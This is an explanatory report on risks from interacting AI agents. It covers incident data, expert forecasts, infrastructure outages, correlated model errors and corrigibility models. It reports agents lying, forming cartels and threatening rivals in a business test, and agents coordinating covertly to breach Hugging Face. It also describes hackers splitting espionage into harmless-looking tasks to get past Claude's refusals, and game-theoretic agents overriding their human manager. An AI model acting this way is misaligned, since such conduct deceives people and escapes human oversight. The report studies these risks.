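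An agent's behaviour can also change quickly with its training. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that after Anthropic trained Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Results for one model may therefore not hold for its successor, and training agents to resist exploitation can make them treat others worse.

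Most of this evidence concerns agents from one developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through channels their developer had not intended and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. One company built and ran all of these agents, so the incident was not a case of fragmentation. The agents in Anthropic's conversion test were also copies of one model, but their instructions divided them. The test therefore shows that separately given instructions can cause a fight even between identically built agents.

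Researchers could test whether agents from different developers would do better or worse by repeating the conversion test with one agent each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and comparing the results with those from three copies of each model. A mixed group might find it harder to reach a truce if the agents had learned different ways to signal one, but it might also avoid some failures that happen when every agent makes the same choice at once. Payne's war games, the nearest existing comparison, did not settle the question. A fair test would need many runs, several kinds of task, and agents with no more access than a real employer would give them.

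## How often do such failures happen, and do they spread between sectors?

Nobody knows how often separately built AI systems cause harm by interacting. Public databases of AI incidents contain few clear cases, but they probably miss many. Failures do spread between sectors. Three recent, well-documented ones spread through shared infrastructure, and none of them involved AI systems with incompatible goals.

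### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database publicly lists events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, reviews the reports that people submit, many of which are news articles. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect and classify news stories. It also covers hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet.

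Both can record events involving several AI systems, but these events are hard to count. The entry *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles* lists four "systems", including the company Waymo and automated driving systems in general. A search for entries with more than one system could therefore also return accidents that involved only one.

Warnings can also inflate the count. The OECD monitor's entry *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026) covers research by MIT, Stanford and others into how interacting agents might destroy systems or use up resources. Anyone counting entries about interacting agents would have to separate such findings from harm to the public.

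The best available estimate comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's incidents into categories. One broad group, covering AI safety, failures and limitations, accounts for 22% of them. Malicious use accounts for 35%, or 426 incidents, so the total must be about 1,200 and the safety group about 270. (The total has since passed 1,400.)

Multi-agent risks are one of six categories in the safety group, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative puts the "overwhelming majority" of the group's incidents in a different category, lack of capability or robustness. If that majority is nine in ten, about 27 incidents remain for the other five categories, and multi-agent failures would make up at most about 2% of the database.

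The labels are not very reliable, however. A language model assigns them, and the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* calls the method a proof of concept. The model may also have had no label for multi-agent risks. The database's page on the robotaxi collision refers to a 23-category version of MIT's list, and the 23 categories MIT published in 2024 did not include multi-agent risks, which MIT added in 2025.

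### Why nobody can give a rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times a failure could have happened. Suppose a researcher finds 30 interaction failures in a year. The failure rate is 1% if the systems interacted 3,000 times that year, but one in 100 million if they interacted three billion times.

Nobody keeps a cross-sector count of how often separately developed AI systems interact. Robotaxi companies do not publish how often their cars encounter a competitor's, and a hospital may not know whether a person or a program at the insurer reviewed its claim.

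The number of failures is also uncertain. NIST's *Global Perspective AI Incident Management Risks Responses and Gaps*, a set of slides on the US standards agency's website, notes that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Databases that rely on news also favour visible events, so they are more likely to record a robotaxi blocking a street than an insurer's software underpaying a clinic.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) add in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. An investigator might need those records from every organisation involved in an interaction failure, since each may have seen only its own side of the interaction.

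Organisations that must report harm usually report it to their own sector's authority. In the United States, robotaxi companies report crashes to the road safety regulator, while medical device makers report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. If a driverless car and a hospital's dispatch software together delayed an ambulance, the two regulators might receive separate reports that nobody connected, or no report at all.

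### What experts expect

There is no reliable count of such failures, so researchers have asked experts for their judgement. The largest such study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 specialists that ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 109 of them claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

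For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, such as the collapse of democracy, within five years.

Multi-agent risks ranked outside the top five for severity, and also outside the top five when all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. For severity, dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49 out of 5, and false information came fifth with 3.44.

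Even so, the experts on average gave multi-agent risks a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming governments and companies made reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. That range follows because the average estimate for each of the 24 risks was at least 5%, and multi-agent risks were not among the five that exceeded 10%.

Nothing in the record so far is close to a catastrophe on this scale. The Überlingen air collision killed 71 people and did not involve AI. The experts were predicting the effects of systems that companies had not yet deployed widely, so they cannot be proved wrong from the record. One expert feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and could not "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong.

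The researchers give better reasons to doubt the numbers. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and worried people may be more willing to answer such surveys. The researchers say their results match those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a 5% estimate could correspond to 0.5% elsewhere.

The 24 risks also overlap. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures, because the same disaster could count under several risks. For example, a cyberattack by a group of AI agents could count under both multi-agent risks and cyberattacks. If each risk had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 71%, only if the risks were independent.

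The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each risk, and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. They rated each sector separately, so the results do not show whether a failure in one would spread to another.

Researchers may still have good reason to study a risk outside the top five. *Expert Survey* (2025) scored each area of AI safety and security research as its importance multiplied by how easily researchers could make progress. Work on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly.

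### A small literature, built largely on scenarios

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the Delphi study's categories, shows that researchers only recently began to treat interactions between AI agents as a separate subject. It now lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks. The 2024 version drew on 43 frameworks and had no separate category for multi-agent risks, though some of those frameworks may have mentioned such risks under other headings.

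Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin reviewed the field in December 2025 and knew of no earlier study that examined AI, systemic risk and interactions between agents together. They define a systemic risk by the extent of its consequences, even if the event is unlikely.

Their first scenario is an electricity grid in which AI agents trade power. It includes four harmful patterns: agents all making the same trade at once, agents keeping prices high without an agreement, chaotic price movements, and agents developing their own ways to communicate.

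For example, suppose 100,000 homes have batteries that charge at 5 kilowatts, and each home's agent starts charging when the price of electricity falls below 10 cents. When the price falls to 9 cents, demand jumps by 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Each agent saves its owner money, but the grid must supply the extra power immediately.

In the second scenario, agents that deal with social welfare develop shared norms that amount to scoring people, although nobody set up a scoring system. Both scenarios draw on published research about how AI agents behave and are useful for deciding what to monitor. But the events are hypothetical, so the study provides no evidence about how often such events happen.

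Darius and colleagues also argue that systemic risks depend on the field where they arise, and that the pattern of interactions behind a financial collapse would probably not occur elsewhere. If so, the 2010 flash crash is weak evidence about what AI will do in hospitals.

### San Francisco's power cut

A failure can cross sectors in two ways. In a chain, one sector's failure causes the next, as when a power cut stops the trains. In a common-cause failure, several sectors fail together because they depend on the same thing, but none of them causes the others to fail.

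On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street, some at intersections.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the power cut caused a surge of these requests, and Waymo acknowledged that slow replies added to the congestion. It had introduced the checks when its fleet was smaller.

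A small shortage of staff can cause a long delay. Suppose robotaxis send 50 requests for help a minute and remote workers can answer 40. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 requests are waiting and a new one takes five minutes to reach a worker. A robotaxi that waits five minutes at an intersection may block others, which could then need help too.

The failure spread from the power supply to the traffic lights and then to the cars. The cars were driven by AI, but there was no conflict of goals, since the electricity company, the city and Waymo all wanted traffic to move. The cars did interfere with each other by competing for the same remote workers, but they all belonged to one company.

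### Virginia's data centres

In another failure, on 10 July 2024, the electricity grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated and found that all of the lost demand came from data centres. According to Reuters, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia had switched to backup power.

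It began when a lightning-protection device on a high-voltage line failed and caused a short circuit. Many short circuits clear by themselves, for example when a branch touches a line and falls away, so automatic equipment switches the line back on to check whether the fault has gone. This fault was permanent. The equipment tried three times from each end of the line, and NERC counted six faults in 82 seconds, each of which briefly lowered the voltage across the area.

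Data centres have backup systems that protect their computers from such dips. NERC found that some of these systems count the dips and, after three within a minute, switch the data centre to its own power until someone reconnects it by hand. The six faults were about 16 seconds apart on average, so three of them would span about 33 seconds. If they had been 40 seconds apart, three would have spanned 80 seconds and the counters would not have reached their limit.

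With so much demand gone, the grid briefly had too much power, and voltage and frequency rose. Operators brought the voltage back down and there was no blackout, but a larger loss of demand could be more dangerous.

The Virginia case is a clear interaction failure because the harm came from combining two rules that are each sensible on their own. Retrying the line makes sense when most faults are temporary, and leaving the grid makes sense for a data centre when the supply seems unstable.

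The data centres may have been running AI programs, but the equipment that disconnected them followed fixed rules. The grid and the data centres both need a stable supply, so their goals were mostly compatible, but the backup systems protected the data centres' computers regardless of the effect on the grid. The disturbance spread through shared power lines. AI increases this risk mainly by adding more and larger data centres to the grid.

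### Amazon's cloud outage

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a database service at Amazon's cloud computing centre in northern Virginia stopped working. Many other Amazon services depend on it, and some problems lasted until the following afternoon. Those affected included Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority.

Amazon attributes the outage to the software that maintains the service's entry in the internet's address system, which tells other computers where to find it. One program writes plans that list the addresses to use, and three copies of a second program apply them. The copies work independently so that if one fails, the others can continue.

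That night, one copy was unusually slow. The table shows what happened, with invented plan numbers:

| Step | Slow copy | Fast copy | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Checks that plan 10 is newer than the plan in use, then gets delayed | – | 9 |
| **2** | – | Applies plan 50 | 50 |
| **3** | Applies plan 10, relying on its earlier check | – | 10 |
| **4** | – | Deletes old plans, including plan 10 | None |

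After the last step, the service had no addresses, so other computers could not find it. The error also prevented the software from applying a new plan, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

The outage continued after the repair because the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had so many connections to restore that attempts expired before it could finish them. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system. As in San Francisco, a backlog prolonged the failure.

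Amazon's account describes ordinary automation, not AI. The copies failed to coordinate even though they had the same goal and one company had designed them to work together. The outage also supports Perrow's warning that backups can add new ways to fail, because a single copy could not have overwritten another's work.

The outage affected banking, government and entertainment, but it was mostly a common-cause failure. Snapchat and Lloyds both had problems because they relied on Amazon's cloud, not because one disrupted the other.

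### Have AI systems from different sectors clashed?

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which AI systems from two sectors had incompatible goals and clearly caused harm by interacting. The clearest failures between systems with opposed interests happened in experiments or within one sector, as in the flash crash.

The closest real case is the billing dispute between American hospitals and insurers, though whether it crosses sectors depends on how sectors are defined. The Delphi study, which adapted a standard list of North American industries, put insurers under finance and hospitals under health care. By that definition, a hospital's coding software and an insurer's claims software are AI systems from two sectors with opposed objectives. But the harm is not well established. The Peterson Health Technology Institute did not measure how much clinics without AI lost through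 insurers' broad payment cuts.

A lack of documented cases is stronger evidence against large failures than against small ones. Amazon published a detailed account of its outage within days, and NERC published its review of the Virginia disturbance within about six months. If AI systems from two sectors had caused a failure on that scale, someone would probably have investigated it. But if insurers' and hospitals' software interacted in a way that cost each small clinic a few hundred dollars a month, the loss might never appear in an incident database.

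## Is separate development the cause, or is it opposed interests or uniformity?

When a hospital's billing software and an insurer's claims software drive up costs for both organizations, the cause may be that the systems were developed separately, or that the hospital and the insurer want different things. The cause matters because the remedies can conflict. Building systems together helps if separation is the problem, but makes matters worse if the greater danger is that everyone relies on the same technology. Separate development may prevent more harm than it causes.

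One way to compare these explanations is to imagine changing a single supposed cause and ask whether the failure would still happen.

### Separate development

The best argument for blaming separate development is that AI systems learn to deal with what they encounter in training. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies severe AI conflicts, argues that a system will usually do well against counterparts similar to those it trained with. Nobody can guarantee that similarity if another company builds the counterpart.

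Human cultures are a parallel case. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42–48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies. An offer of 27% that is normal in one society might be rejected in another. The Center on Long-Term Risk also cites studies in which people cooperated less with players from other cultures, but calls this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

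If separate development is the main cause, failures should be common between different organisations' systems and rare between systems built by the same organisation. The drone boats' mismatched software fits this pattern, but Waymos have blocked other Waymos, and Amazon's cloud failed because copies of its own program got out of sync. Even identical training procedures can produce incompatible systems, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, because training starts from random values. So even a single developer has to test its systems together.

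### Opposed interests

Suppose one software company supplied both the hospital and the insurer. It could make both programs interpret a doctor's note the same way and flag missing test results before the hospital sends a claim. If 40 of every 100 denials came from such mix-ups and 60 from disagreement about what the insurer should pay for, a common supplier could prevent those 40. The hospital would still want a program that finds every condition it can bill for, and the insurer would still want one that helps it challenge those charges. A supplier that refused to build both would risk losing a customer to a rival.

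A common supplier might also create a new problem, because it would know how far each side was willing to go and could help them settle at the expense of the employers and patients who pay the premiums.

If opposed interests are the cause, harmful clashes should occur mainly where people already had a dispute, and should continue until somebody changes the incentives. That fits medical billing and arms races well, but not the Virginia data centres, whose operators had no dispute with the operators of the electricity grid.

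Speed can change how a dispute ends, so the claim that AI only speeds up old disputes is also too simple. The patrol boats at the disputed reef, for example, could open fire before their commanders had time to react.

### Can capable agents bargain their way out?

An optimistic reply is that capable AI agents will negotiate instead of fighting. This draws on an idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that parties with clear rights, enforceable promises and low bargaining costs can agree on the least costly solution, no matter who holds the right at the start.

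Suppose two driverless cars meet on a narrow street. Reversing would cost car A's company $3 in lost time and car B's company $1. If the law requires A to reverse, A's company can pay B's company $2 to have B reverse instead, which leaves each company $1 better off. If the law requires B to reverse, it does. In both cases, the car that costs less to reverse is the one that reverses.

AI agents could exchange offers in a fraction of a second, so bargaining should become easier. The other conditions are harder to meet. If no law settles which car must reverse, both may demand payment. If nobody can enforce the deal, B may take the money and stay where it is.

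Even when all the conditions hold, well-informed and rational agents can fail to agree. In the case where A must reverse, a deal saves $2 in total, which the companies have to divide. Suppose A's software will pay at most $2, which gives B half the saving, while B's software will accept no less than $2.60, which gives B 80%. Both agents know all the costs and each other's rule, and both would prefer any price between $1 and $3 to no deal. But neither changes its limit, so A reverses and loses $3.

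Giving way would do an agent less harm this time, but an agent that accepts every offer will soon receive worse ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that agents may therefore commit to rejecting offers they consider unfair, and that separately developed agents may have different ideas of fairness. They could try to agree on one idea of fairness first, but each candidate would favour one side, so they would face the same problem again. Agents can also start with different beliefs about each other. If one considers a threat real and the other considers it a bluff, they can end up in conflict even though both behave sensibly.

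The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks human developers may be better placed than their systems to settle on a rule in advance, because the developers don't yet know which rule would favour them. Its argument concerns AI far more powerful than a robotaxi and rests on simple models. The truces that Anthropic's agents reached over a shared computer are more encouraging, but those agents were copies of one model, so they probably applied similar standards of fairness.

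### The arithmetic of failing alike

Uniformity can be more dangerous than conflict because identical systems make the same mistakes, so one can't serve as a backup for the other. Suppose a hospital's software and a pharmacy's software each miss 5% of dangerous drug combinations. If their failures are independent, both systems miss the same combination in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If the systems are identical, this happens in 5% of cases, 20 times as often.

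Most pairs of systems fall somewhere in between. If each fails with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is:

*p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 5% and *ρ* at 0.5, both systems fail in about 2.6% of cases, still more than ten times the rate for independent systems. If uniformity is the main danger, one fault should harm many organisations at once, and using different suppliers should limit the damage.

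### When two firms share a better algorithm

People often compare technological monoculture to a field with a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the many others are ordinary. A firm's recruiters put the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the two firms' recruiters never pick the same ordinary candidate. The algorithm puts the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring that person:

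| | B uses its recruiters | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its recruiters** | A 37.5%, B 37.5% | A 35%, B 45% |
| **A uses the algorithm** | A 45%, B 35% | A 36%, B 36% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a lower chance of hiring the best person than if neither had. When the firms use their own recruiters instead, they have two separate chances to spot that person. If both use the algorithm, whichever firm hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice.

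The loss here is small, since the chance that either firm hires the outstanding candidate falls from 75% to 72%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The harm to individuals may be greater, because if every employer uses the same flawed system, it may reject the same person everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks.

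*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with an expected 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. But random ranking is an odd standard for a good labour market, because if all 20 firms ranked applicants perfectly for the same job, they would interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. To find out whether the models treat people unfairly, researchers have to check whether the models make the same mistakes.

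### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Several measurements suggest that separately developed models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

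Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without any shared insight or bias.

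Copies of a single model add even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an error correlation of about 0.68 between copies. By a standard formula, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), ten copies with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

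Long before language models, software engineers tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written versions failed together more often than chance would predict. Programmers with similar training can misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, so separate development does not guarantee different mistakes.

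Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the same idea with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, the expected reliability would have been roughly 0.95, so voting achieved 44% of the expected gain. When all the programs came from one model, it achieved less than 30%. Using several developers' models therefore helps, but much less than you would expect from the number of developers.

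Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this similarity comes from the models. Models may agree because some questions are hard, just as two unrelated students will both fail the hardest exam questions. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply and sometimes became slightly negative. However, researchers infer difficulty from how many models fail, so questions affected by a blind spot that all the models share will simply look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models for comparison. They could not tell whether the agreement came from shared blind spots or from the difficulty of the questions.

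When two systems miss a dangerous drug combination, the patient faces the same danger whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on why they missed it. Using a different supplier may help if they missed it because they are alike, but a combination that is hard to detect may require a test or a specialist.

Agreement can also be useful. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put language models in a simulated market for one asset whose true value the researchers controlled. As models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every model the same market commentary, which falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

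The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so some of them may just have been following instructions. Each market used copies of a single model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models deviated from the correct trade in more similar ways, and that sharing a developer made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, buying from several leading companies will protect customers less as the models improve.

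### The CrowdStrike failure

The clearest example of a uniformity failure came from security software, not a language model. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update relied on 21 inputs, but another part of Falcon supplied only 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because earlier updates had never needed the 21st input. When the new update tried to read the missing input, the computers crashed.

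Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It still caused disruption around the world because many organisations that run critical services used Falcon. Airlines grounded flights, and some banks could not serve their customers. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions detected at 759 of 2,232 monitored American hospitals (34%). At least 239 of the affected services dealt directly with patient care, including some for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most of the affected hospital services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days.

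CrowdStrike had built both parts, so separate development did not cause the fault, and no one's interests conflicted. Uniformity explains why a small programming error reached so many sectors on the same morning. Variety in operating systems limited the damage, because Linux and Mac computers were unaffected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages*. Falcon uses AI to detect attacks, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as separate from that AI.

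CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging provides some of the protection of variety without anyone having to change suppliers, because different machines run different versions for a while.

### When separation protects

If uniformity is dangerous, some separation must be worth keeping. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler made a broader case for separation. He challenged the assumption that advanced AI would be a single mind-like agent, and expected a growing range of AI services instead. The entry *AI Services (CAIS)* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources and time. These limits distinguish a service from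 an agent with an open-ended goal.

To design a bridge, for example, an engineer could use one service to draft plans, another to check whether the bridge would hold and a third to estimate the cost. The engineer would make the final choice. No service would need a goal beyond its own task, and a separately built checker might notice an error in the draft. Drexler argues that services allow competition and adversarial checks, and that collusion between AI systems is easy to disrupt, but acknowledges that services also bring risks, such as misuse.

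If Drexler is right, replacing several services with one general agent should let more errors through. In the programming experiment, voting worked better with several models than with one, which gives this some support. Drexler observes in a recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that AI systems with many components have become dominant. But many of those components now run on the same few foundation models. If the bridge's designer and checker use the same model, the engineer may be getting only one opinion. Customers may also want things Drexler's services avoid, such as an agent they can simply tell to make money.

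Separation also limits power. A single system could end the billing dispute by deciding what every American hospital may charge and every insurer must pay. But whoever controlled it could make those decisions in their own favour, and a patient it refused to cover would have no other insurer to turn to. Dividing AI into services does not remove this danger, because one company could own most of the services.

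The Center on Long-Term Risk nevertheless leans towards a joint system in cases where rival AIs might otherwise fight a catastrophic war, because a single system has no rival to bargain with. It concedes that the developers would still have to settle their disagreements about what the system should do. Most failures in hospitals and on roads are far too minor to justify giving one system so much control.

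### Common rules without common models

Each explanation fits some failures better than others:

| Failure | Best explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflicting orders at Überlingen** | Separate development | A rule about which order takes priority |
| **Medical billing disputes** | Opposed interests | Different payment rules or an enforceable agreement |
| **The CrowdStrike crash** | Uniformity | More variety or staged updates |
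| **Patriot missiles fired at friendly aircraft** | No independent check | A connection to other radars |

The Patriot case shows that separation protects people only when the separate systems can share what they detect. The flash crash of 2010 fits more than one row of the table, because separate firms had written the programs, buyers and sellers had opposed interests, and the fast traders all tried to sell at about the same time.

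Insurers need similar distinctions, because they can spread the cost of unrelated accidents but may go bankrupt if all their customers claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) separates single points of failure, losses that many customers suffer from the same outside event, and harm from agents' interactions. The last group includes both harm from missing conventions and harm from opposed interests, which need different remedies.

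When systems lack shared conventions, they need common rules but not a common model. A rule can specify what systems must do when they interact and let each company decide how its own system works. A limit on how much cruise control may amplify a slowdown would do this. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects developers to find it easier to agree on compatible features than to build one system together. Such agreements can work with little enforcement when anyone who breaks them is worse off, as with driving on the same side of the road. An agreement to limit advertising or weapons needs stronger enforcement, because each side can gain by cheating.

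A badly designed rule can make systems fail in the same way even if their software differs, as with the home batteries that all start charging at the same low price. Under a better rule, each battery would wait a random time of up to 30 minutes. The sudden 500-megawatt jump in demand would then become a rise of about 17 megawatts a minute, which would give the grid's operators time to respond.

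## Can harmful interactions be found before deployment?

Developers can find some harmful interactions before deployment. Testing each system alone misses failures that occur only when systems interact, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test in full. A hazard analysis can narrow the search to the combinations most likely to hurt someone. Simulations, shared tests, staged releases and monitoring can catch some of the remaining problems, but most of these methods work best when competing companies cooperate.

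### Why the number of tests grows so fast

Twenty systems can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. They can form more than a million groups of two or more.

Testing systems in pairs can miss failures that appear only in groups of three. Suppose system A's output feeds B, B's feeds C, and C's feeds A, with gains of 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9. The product of the gains is about 1.19, so a disturbance grows each time it goes around the loop. A test of any two of these systems would not find the loop, because it needs all three.

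Updates make old results unreliable. When one of the 20 systems changes, engineers would have to retest 19 pairs and 171 groups of three. If every system changes once a month, on different days, they would have to run 380 pair tests and 3,420 three-system tests a month. Customers also keep using old versions. With three versions of each system in use, the 190 pairs become 1,710.

Each test also has to be run many times. If a pair fails once in 10,000 encounters, there is about a 90% chance that the failure won't appear in 1,000 simulated encounters. Engineers would need to simulate about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

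Chiodo and Müller point out that halving the number of systems cuts the number of interactions to about a quarter. They add that driverless cars had trained mostly on roads full of human drivers and only marginally on how to deal with each other.

### Safe agents can form an unsafe group

A group of AI agents can lack a safety property that every agent in it has. Anderson's example is GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for espionage, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers split their campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. An agent that reliably refuses obviously harmful requests could still do its share of the work, because its own task looked harmless.

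Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a related result about corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They build on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which models a single agent that can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a sensible person will approve the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait for approval.

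Real people make mistakes, which weakens that reason. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the person's decisions are. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent waits if *μ* is between −*σ*²/(2*β*) and *σ*²/(2*β*). If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent waits when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5, and acts without asking when *μ* is above 0.5.

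Their main example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign for the same firm. A marketing manager oversees both, but either agent can override the manager and launch its campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both run, they split the budget 40/60, so the combined result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. In each cell, the first number is what agent 1 expects and the second is what agent 2 expects:

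| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would pass a test if tested alone. If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48), and agent 2 likewise prefers to wait if agent 1 scraps its campaign. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 still prefers to launch (−0.10 against −0.18). Both override the manager, although each expected a better result if both waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

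The problem disappears if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution then adds the same amount to all three of an agent's options, so it cannot change which one is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that under this condition, any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group. They call the condition "knife-edge" because a small departure from it can break this guarantee. If two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, an agent with a mean estimate of 0.4 behaves as if the estimate were 0.55 and stops waiting when the other agent acts. An agent with an estimate of 0.2 would still wait, however, so a small departure affects only agents already close to the limit.

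The model assumes two agents and one overseer who knows the true value of each action. The agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and do not revise their estimates, even though each knows the other disagrees. Real agents could discuss the campaigns first, which might help them agree to wait or let them mislead each other. The single-agent result is also sensitive to its assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong post about a related model, argues that small changes can make an agent resist correction if the game repeats, the person is not fully rational, or asking for feedback carries a penalty.

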